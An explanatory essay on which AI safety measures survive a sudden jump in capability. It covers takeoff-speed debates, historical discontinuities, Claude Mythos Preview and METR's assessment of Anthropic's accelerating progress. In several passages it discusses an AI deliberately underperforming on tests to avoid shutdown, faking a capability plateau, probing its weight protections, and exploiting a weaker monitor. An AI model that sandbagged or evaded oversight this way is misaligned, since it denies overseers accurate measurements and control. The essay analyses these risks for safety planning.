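# AI safety measures that still help after a sudden capability jump

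## What is a sudden capability jump, and why does it matter for AI safety?

A sudden capability jump is an increase in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted, and that is over before anyone next measures the system and can change its safeguards. Developers of advanced AI rely heavily on testing a model, comparing the result with a level they have marked as dangerous, and tightening safeguards as their models approach that level. This works while capabilities rise in small steps. After a large jump, some safety measures keep working and others fail, which affects where the people who fund and build AI safety should put their effort.

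Suppose a developer tests a model in March and finds that it can't do anything dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network without help. The developer then trains a successor and, expecting a modest improvement, schedules the next tests for the end of June. By the middle of April the successor can break into such networks. For the ten weeks until the tests, the developer runs it under safeguards chosen for a model that couldn't.

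Suppose the developer had already secured its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, against theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The protections are as strong against outside thieves in April as they were in March, but the model is now more valuable to steal and may itself be able to probe the protections from within. A promise to stop training once a model can break into networks doesn't help during those ten weeks, because nobody knows that the model can do this. The promise can be of some help at the end of June, if the developer keeps it and the harm has not already happened.

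Good conduct that the developer trained into the model can help in April even if nobody has noticed the change. But conduct learned by a weaker system may not hold up in one that can do things the training never covered. Limits built into the chips also work without anyone noticing the change, as long as they were there when the chips left the factory. Such chips might, for instance, report very large training runs or stop working without a renewed licence. A government that starts designing them at the end of June will not have them in time.

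### Jumps, checks and gradualist measures

A *check* is any occasion on which people measure a system's capabilities and can change the safeguards, such as an evaluation, a review before release, or a periodic risk report. A test whose result never reaches anyone with the authority to act is not a check, nor is a board meeting without measurements. A *gradualist measure*, such as the promise to stop, is a safety measure that works only if dangerous capabilities arrive in steps small enough that people can notice and respond.

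Whether a rise in capability counts as a jump therefore depends partly on how often the developer tests. If a model unexpectedly goes from harmless to dangerous in six weeks, that is a jump for a developer that tests every quarter but not for one that tests every week.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological progress, measures how far a jump departs from the trend by counting the years of earlier progress that would have brought the same gain. It uses this measure in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work). In computer chess, the best ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of progress. The group acknowledges that extending the old trend takes judgement, so two people with the same data can disagree about how large a jump was,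 or whether there was one.

### Calendar time, inputs and true breaks

A rise can look sudden on the calendar and quite ordinary against what went into it. Imagine that a model's score on some test goes up 10 points with every tenfold increase in inputs, meaning data, research effort and compute (the computing power that goes into training or running AI). Doubling the inputs then adds about 3 points. Two developers, with invented figures, test once a quarter:

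| | Inputs, quarter by quarter | Score, quarter by quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in time only | 1, 2, 4, 8, 800 | 50, 53, 56, 59, 79 |
| Jump in inputs | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 50, 53, 56, 59, 79 |

The scores alone cannot distinguish these developers. But the one that went to 800 units knew it was about to use a hundred times more input than before, and the old relation predicted its score of 79. It could also have tested at 80 units and found a score of 69. The developer that went to 16 units had good reason to expect 62. Something, perhaps a new training method, had changed the score that a given amount of input produces, and the developer could not have foreseen this from how much input it planned to use.

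In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests that the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero were closer to a jump in time, because their leap looks much less pronounced when plotted against learning effort instead of dates.

Capabilities can grow quickly without growing discontinuously. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the dispute discussed below, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. An early tripling from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a minor journal, while a later one from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the growth rate is the same. Readings taken every six months would be 22, 39, 67, 115, 200. With a discontinuity, they might instead be 22, 39, 67, 67, 200, and no system at 115 would ever exist. Frequent checks can therefore catch fast continuous growth partway, but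 they can only shorten the time before someone notices a discontinuous jump.

### Where the dispute comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a superior successor, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Strictly speaking, this is fast continuous growth, because, as AI Impacts points out, each cycle is only a little faster than the one before. To people, though, the outcome could look much like a sudden jump.

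In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over that loop in a series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since published as an e-book. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventions would build on one another over decades, with no single decisive moment. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human-like to far beyond human in a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

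In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) restated the gradual view for the age of machine learning. He argued that it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of a thing than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already change the world a great deal. He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

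The name "slow takeoff" for this view has caused much confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used it for a process lasting decades or centuries, as AI Impacts records, whereas an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year. Tom Davidson's model is faster still, although capability in it rises continuously with compute and research effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the model's central prediction as about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than one more year to significantly superhuman systems.

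Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this argument in late 2021. Yudkowsky replied, according to Astral Codex Ten, that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, and still surprise everyone who was watching the quantities they cared about at the time. He also doubted that the underlying progress is smooth, citing the step from chimpanzee to human. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between monkey and chimpanzee, with unremarkable results, then roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzee and human, after which came language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so large gains were available but unused until selection began to favor it. He argued that AI companies, by contrast, constantly select for usefulness and will pick up easy gains as they appear. His answer is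 a fair reason to give the chimpanzee example little weight, but it does not rule out a jump, and Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI has a reason to do badly on tests if it expects people to switch it off when they learn how capable it is. Its real abilities could then grow steadily while its test results stay flat, however often people test it, until it no longer needs to hide what it can do.

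If AI capabilities grow gradually, developers can experiment on systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, governments have time to see what is coming, and nobody has to get every detail right beforehand. If capabilities jump suddenly, safety measures have to be ready in advance, without trial and error.

Kulveit goes much further and argues that the premise underlies most disagreements about AI safety, not only the one over speed. People who expect a break tend to sort AI systems into two kinds. Systems before the break are too weak to kill anyone or to help with alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and they deceive badly if at all. Systems after it could kill people, help with alignment, and deceive without anyone being able to notice. On this view, little that researchers learn about the earlier systems applies to the later ones.

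On the continuous view, there are intermediate systems that people can learn from. Kulveit gives the example of a large model whose developers track its performance on a set of deception tasks throughout training. At some point the model deceives clumsily, rather than going from hopeless at deception to unbeatable in one training step. The developers see this and can slow down, experiment on the model and show the evidence to others. Kulveit adds that continuity does not make anyone safe, because people could align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

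The claim that so many disputes share this root is Kulveit's judgement of the field, and he gives no count to support it. He also guesses that the intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from observations about the world, which would explain why years of debate have changed so few of them. The question still matters in practice because some developers rely on continuity in their planning. Google DeepMind's safety plan, for example, explicitly assumes that progress is approximately continuous.

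A commenter on the post imagined a new algorithm that takes a system from nothing to the level of a small child in one day, and to superintelligence the next. This progress would be continuous but seems to bring none of the benefits of continuity. Kulveit answered that the developer still chooses whether to continue training, and with quick enough oversight would stop near human level. Another commenter objected that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at that point. The first commenter's objection seems right for any developer without quick enough oversight. Capability that rises faster than people can observe and respond is as bad for safety as a discontinuity, which is why the definition of a jump refers to checks rather than mathematical continuity.

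### How developers make, test and release a frontier model

Developers first pre-train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and receives rewards for success. The model becomes more capable during both stages, so a danger can appear well before there is a finished product to test.

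OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages that a model goes through. In research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) with no live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, OpenAI releases it to customers and the public. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and those reviews are the most visible checks.

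The safeguards that each check can trigger depend on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards during development, but only for models that reach the next threshold, "Critical", whether or not it plans to deploy them. A model that went from below High to Critical within one training run would need those development safeguards before any test had shown that it needed them.

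OpenAI has been moving checks earlier since July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are rigorous, evidence-based arguments like those used in other safety-critical industries. In November, it agreed to give four outside organisations access to internal material, including checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Other checks are much further apart. OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier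 Governance Framework for enterprises*.

Stopping a model can be very quick, but someone must first find a reason to stop it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command.

Internal deployment is the stage outsiders see least of, and it can last for months. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that GPT-6 Astra raised his team's productivity so much before its general release that some plans moved forward by six months. This is one manager's estimate of his own company's product, but it shows why internal use matters here, since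 the model may be speeding up work on its successor before the public has seen it.

In November 2026, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and he recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Tech Trenches notes that the 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and that Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

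The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a waiting period but wants the model in public use for at least 90 days of it. He argues that a model its developer does not trust with the public is an even worse choice for building the next one. He also expects the capability gap between internal and public models to grow as progress speeds up, because more progress will happen in the same number of months. If scores on a test rise 3 points a quarter, an internal model four months ahead of the public one scores 4 points higher. If progress becomes four times as fast, the difference is 16 points, and four times as much progress also happens between checks made at a fixed interval.

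## How likely are capabilities to jump between two checks?

Nobody has a well-founded probability for a jump between two checks. The evidence is a survey of past technologies, benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI) and an outside assessment of Anthropic from November 2026. It suggests that a single leap from harmless systems to overwhelming ones is improbable. But leaps equal to about half a year of progress do happen, and the ordinary progress between two fixed checks is growing.

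### What Google DeepMind assumes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, which assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort rise fairly gradually. Shah, Irpan and colleagues need this assumption because they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

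The assumption allows DeepMind to test its safety methods on each generation of models and find mistakes as they arise. It also lets the company design safeguards only for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and leave anything more powerful for later. DeepMind also prepares safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold, and the accuracy of those forecasts depends on the trend behind them.

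The assumption rules out only jumps that are both "large" and "general". A model could suddenly become much better at breaking into computers while its other abilities stayed on trend. That would be consistent with the assumption, but it could still do a great deal of harm.

Shah and colleagues make no assumption about calendar time. They think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and start a feedback loop like the one I. J. Good described, leaving people very little time to notice a problem and react. They suggest that AI may have to do more of the safety work so that the reaction speeds up too. A developer that accepts this reasoning has good reason to schedule checks by inputs instead of dates, for instance at every doubling of training compute.

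The condition that inputs grow gradually may not hold. Research effort is an input, and it can rise abruptly once AI systems do research. If a company with 1,000 researchers switches on AI agents that do the work of 9,000 more, its research effort rises tenfold in a week. A jump in capability soon afterwards would be consistent with approximate continuity. So approximate continuity is easier to defend than the claim that there will be time to react, which does not follow from it.

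### Jumps in older technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. Ten events each clearly brought more progress than another century of the earlier trend would have, and five more clearly brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 departed from the extrapolated trend by at least ten years, but the earlier records were so erratic that it is hard to say what progress to expect from them.

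The atomic bomb is the most famous of the ten. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half as effective as TNT to roughly twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as effective.

Some of the ten happened because somebody decided to build something extreme. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell it existed because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. In the First World War, the German army built a gun that could shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose 25 miles, while the previous record Grace knows of was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and could barely hit anything smaller than a city. Perhaps an earlier army could have built such a gun but saw no point in it. Neither case does much to undermine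 DeepMind's assumption, because the builders put in far more, or gave up far more, than anyone had before.

Spending alone doesn't explain the leap in explosive power that came with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives, so part of the leap came from more money. But physicists had also recently discovered fission, a source of energy so much more concentrated than any chemical reaction that no amount of spending on chemical explosives would have produced the same result.

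Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold on a different measure. Aeroplanes flew faster and farther year by year after 1903, but none counted towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly well over a thousand miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, their average speed was around four times that of the fastest regular passenger liner. A ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to reach another continent, so the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this.

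Some of the jumps also started a faster trend. Egyptian builders followed the Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres high, with four successively taller pyramids in about a century, the last 146.5 metres high. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconduction (conducting electricity without resistance) above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 they found a material that superconducts at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 related materials had raised the record to about 125. In both cases, someone who had seen only the first jump could not have known whether it was a single step or a new rate of progress. The same question comes up with recent AI models.

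The ten events affected about ten of the 37 trends, a little over a quarter. This is a weak base rate for AI. The group was searching for discontinuities, so its trends probably contain more of them than a random selection would. The trends also run for decades, or thousands of years for buildings, so a one-in-four chance over a trend's whole history means only a tiny chance in any given three months.

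However, jumps much smaller than a century's worth of progress also matter for safety. A jump worth one year of AI progress could easily carry a model past a threshold, and Grace's study does not count jumps that small. The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. If they were already curving upwards more steeply, as the records of British warships suggest, it was about 11 or 13 years ahead. The study shows that very large jumps are uncommon but do occur, and it supports few further conclusions about AI.

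### Abilities that seem to appear all at once

The way people score a test can also create a threshold. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. On some tasks, such as arithmetic with several digits, smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. Wei's team argued that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that much of the suddenness came from the choice of scoring method.

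To illustrate their argument, suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column rises sharply towards the end. Someone who had tracked the accuracy on single digits would have expected the sharp rise.

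This is only partly reassuring, because many kinds of harm are all-or-nothing too. An attack on a computer network succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so the danger can rise abruptly even though the skill behind it improves smoothly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has simulated networks on which an AI agent must find and carry out a whole chain of attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that on one of these networks, Cooling Tower, Claude Mythos Preview completed the chain in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. AISI also measures the average number of steps agents complete, which can provide warning before the first complete attack. It did not publish that average for Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, so outsiders cannot tell how gradually models progressed towards completing the chain.

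The dispute over emergence was mainly about making models larger. Since then, the clearest break in the data has come with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves on four measures of progress from 2023 onwards. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and overall those three were best described by one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

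That is probably the best recent example of a new method changing what a given amount of input produces, but it isn't conclusive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that several upward-bending curves with no break also fitted each individual measure well. Reasoning models also need compute of their own to train and run, which may account for part of the jump. Either way, the speed-up lasted, much as it did with the superconductors.

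### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-measured candidate for a capability jump in a single model. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it in April 2026, and considered it so dangerous that it launched Project Glasswing, a programme worth over $100 million, to secure important software.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which also uses internal benchmarks, so the two scales are not interchangeable. Anthropic reports that eight of its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 lay close to a line rising 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at that rate.

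The same event sounds far more dramatic when described as a change in growth rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, compares growth before and after a chosen model. With Opus 4.5 as the dividing point, growth goes from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. With the next model, Opus 4.6, it goes from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast, because the jump is spread over just two months. The multiple is not a reliable estimate of how fast AI is progressing, since it more than doubles when the dividing point moves by one model. The distance from the old line is more useful for judging how unexpected a check's result would have been.

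The jump was somewhat bigger in cyber skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was two to three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a software weakness that somebody has already pointed out.

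It is less clear whether the model was also much better at finding weaknesses. In April and May, 21 notable organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at rates 142 and 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline. Part of that increase may be due to higher spending, as with the *Great Eastern*. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

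Model size could explain much of the rest. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than the Opus tier, although it found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. If the leak is right, Anthropic got a one-time gain from moving to a larger model. Claude Opus 4.7 fits this explanation because it came out after Mythos Preview but scored only about 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual error. However, one reader of the article suggested that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on the outputs of Mythos Preview. In that case, keeping to the old pace might already have depended on the new model.

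If model size explains the jump, Mythos Preview's capabilities rose suddenly over time but much less suddenly relative to the inputs used to train it. Anthropic knew it was training a larger model and could have tested for trouble along the way. There is some evidence that intermediate versions existed, since Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. A developer that relied on tests of the early checkpoint would have underestimated the finished model.

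Anthropic's figures also give a rough base rate for AI models specifically. Of ten models (the eight on the line, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7), one was about five months ahead of the trend. That suggests roughly a one-in-ten chance that a major model from this developer will be that far ahead on this index. Ten models are a very small sample, and they don't show how likely a model is to be two or three years ahead.

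### How fast Anthropic is moving

After Mythos Preview, it was unclear whether progress would return to its earlier trend for good. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work inside the company.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, efficiency gains, headcount and the use of AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work and held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not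 offer them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they do. It acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Outsiders can therefore criticise the benchmark estimate to some extent, but they have to take much of the broader judgement on trust.

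The benchmark estimate is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that other assumptions about the test tasks' relative difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

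METR estimates, partly from the redacted evidence, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team did not fully agree on the estimate. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, meaning those with a result that someone can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower.

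METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI help. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives this figure very little weight, and rightly, because someone who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run them, and they may all fail.

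None of this contradicts DeepMind's assumption. Capability began growing faster while training compute kept growing at its earlier rate, which would look like a break if compute were the only input. But research effort is also an input, and if it includes the work that AI systems do, it has been rising faster too.

The pattern METR describes is also an acceleration rather than a discontinuity, since the trend line gets steeper but has models all along it. METR considered whether the data showed a one-time jump instead, but a lasting change in the trend looked more plausible after the newer unreleased models were included. Mythos Preview may turn out to resemble the first great pyramid, which looked like a single jump but was the start of faster growth. Opus 4.7 is some evidence against a lasting change, but it is only one model, from a smaller tier, and it predates those unreleased models.

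Faster growth is still a problem for anyone who tests on a fixed schedule. The table uses 15 AECI points a year as the old rate, which is close to the various fits to Anthropic's earlier models. It shows how much capability would build up between two checks at that rate, at METR's central benchmark estimate, and at the two figures that would not surprise METR.

| Time between checks | Old rate | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 3 times |
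|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Three months | 3.8 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| Six months | 7.5 | 9.8 | 14.3 | 22.5 |

If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate, someone who checked every six months and still expected the old rate would find a result almost 7 points higher than expected. That gap is larger than the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview beat its trend, and it could arise without a breakthrough. A developer that tested every 13 weeks would have to test about every 7 weeks to keep the capability gains between checks as small as before.

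Careful assessment also takes time. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models would have gained about 6 points during the eleven weeks that METR spent there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR covered. Training finished in July for Model 2, in August and September for Model 3, and in September and October for Model 4. Anthropic's models were therefore changing while METR studied them, and its conclusions describe their state in October.

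The pace may well increase again. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it is not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for accelerated research.

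Well-informed people did not expect this much acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A gradualist measure that uses forecasts to time its safeguards would have been late here, even though capability did not jump suddenly.

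### What people outside the company see

People outside an AI company see only the models it releases, so steady progress inside the company may look to them like a sudden jump. Suppose a developer's best internal model scores 150, 157, 164 and 171 at the ends of four successive quarters, a rate of improvement close to METR's estimate of the current pace. If the developer releases only the first and last of these models, the public sees a 21-point jump from one model to the next. At the old rate, scores would have risen about 11 points in the same nine months.

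The gap can also hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos, and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain. An earlier estimate in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reached a higher figure because it included models that had not come out yet. The difference between 1.7 and METR's 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. The unreleased models matter more as evidence that progress has become faster rather than jumped once. A regulator could reasonably keep its old schedule of checks after a single jump, but it needs a new schedule if progress is now faster.

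Published reports don't fully close the gap. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

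Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, concedes that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the companies. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, since a faster race would make the problem worse. But the redactions mean that governments and other outsiders get fewer measurements than the company has, and get them later, so a rise that Anthropic's staff could follow month by month may look like a sudden jump to everyone else.

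## What decides whether a measure still helps after a jump?

A safety measure can fail after a capability jump because nobody knew that it was needed, because it wasn't ready, because the model had become good enough to beat it, or because somebody had switched it off. Four questions bring out most of these weaknesses in advance:

1. Must someone notice the new capability before the measure acts?
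2. Is the measure in force beforehand, or is its lead time longer than the time left?
3. Does it depend on outdoing the model in skill, or on a limit that skill does not move?
4. Can the model, or people under pressure, undo it?

A measure that waits for a test result depends on somebody running the right test, reading the result correctly and acting on it. Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how much judgement this can take. Teams of specialists worked with the model, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. He thinks some future model will bring a step change and is not convinced that this kind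 of test will catch it in advance.

Lead time is the time from the decision to adopt a measure until it is in force. A measure with a long lead time may work very well after a jump and still be useless to anyone who starts on it only when the danger is close. Suppose a government needs 18 months to bring in a measure and, on current trends, a dangerous capability is 24 months away. A jump worth five months of progress brings the danger forward to month 19, a month after the measure is ready. A jump worth a year, or a doubling in the speed of progress, brings it forward to month 12, six months before the measure is ready.

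Garrabrant (2018) raised an earlier version of the question about skill in *Robustness to Scale*, which asks whether a proposed AI design depends on the system not being too powerful. One test is to imagine that the system completely achieves whatever it is optimising for. A developer may have added restrictions so that the system's best way to reach its goal has a side effect the developer wants. A more capable system may find a way around the restrictions and reach its goal without the side effect.

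Garrabrant also worries about designs whose parts must stay about equally capable. If one part of a system suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. One reader of *Robustness to Scale* doubted that this is a fundamental concern, since parts trained in the same way should have similar abilities. That is reasonable when the parts are trained together, but not when a developer uses last quarter's model to monitor this quarter's. Another reader was ambivalent because developers can often have strong empirical evidence about this. After a jump, though, the evidence from the last check is about a model the developer no longer runs.

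Some limits hold regardless of whether the model or its overseers are more skilled. If a cable carries 10 gigabytes a day, a 1,000-gigabyte file takes 100 days to pass through it. Similarly, a model can't obtain a key that exists only on one computer just by being skilled at operating another. But a capable model might compress the file, find a second cable, or persuade the person who holds the key to use it. A physical limit therefore blocks only the routes it covers, and most real measures also depend partly on skill.

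Measures also fail when a model or a person removes them. A model with enough access might change a software setting, but it cannot plug in a cable that isn't there. People may have new reasons to remove a safeguard after a jump, because a more capable model is worth more money and a competitor may be close behind. A safeguard is more likely to last if removing it is slow or requires the agreement of someone who would not profit from its removal.

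### How strong does a measure have to be?

Many measures hold against a model up to some level of capability and fail above it. If that level is *m*, the measure survives when

capability at the last check + expected growth since then + jump < *m*

The safety margin is *m* minus the capability at the last check. Expected growth uses up some of the margin, and what remains is the largest unexpected jump the measure can withstand.

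Suppose a measure has a margin of 10 points on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year. At that pace, half a year of growth uses up 6.8 points and the measure holds. A surprise of 5.8 points, as large as the one Mythos Preview brought, raises the total to 12.6, and the measure fails. With checks every three months, and stronger safeguards after each one if necessary, the same surprise raises the total to only 9.2. More frequent checks can therefore make an otherwise weak measure sufficient, provided that people can strengthen it quickly. But METR's benchmark estimate puts Anthropic's pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times the old one. At that pace, half a year of growth alone comes to about 13 points, so the measure would fail even without a surprise.

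The margin of 10 is invented because nobody knows *m* for real safeguards on such a scale. A general index is also a poor measure of the particular skill a safeguard has to withstand. Developers can attack their own safeguards with their best current model. If the attack fails, they learn that *m* is above that model's level, but not how far above.

A model's capability at the last check is also uncertain. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 on its public index, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. A cautious designer would start from the top of that interval, about 3 points higher, before allowing for any growth. The error could be much larger if a model deliberately does badly on tests.

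Epoch AI also publishes a range for the next record-setting model's score, which is a starting point for deciding how large a surprise to allow for. Its trend line for reasoning models, fitted before GPT-6 Astra came out, gives a score of 168 for mid-November 2026, and the top of the 90 per cent range is 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, so a designer who had planned for the top of the range would have had no margin left.

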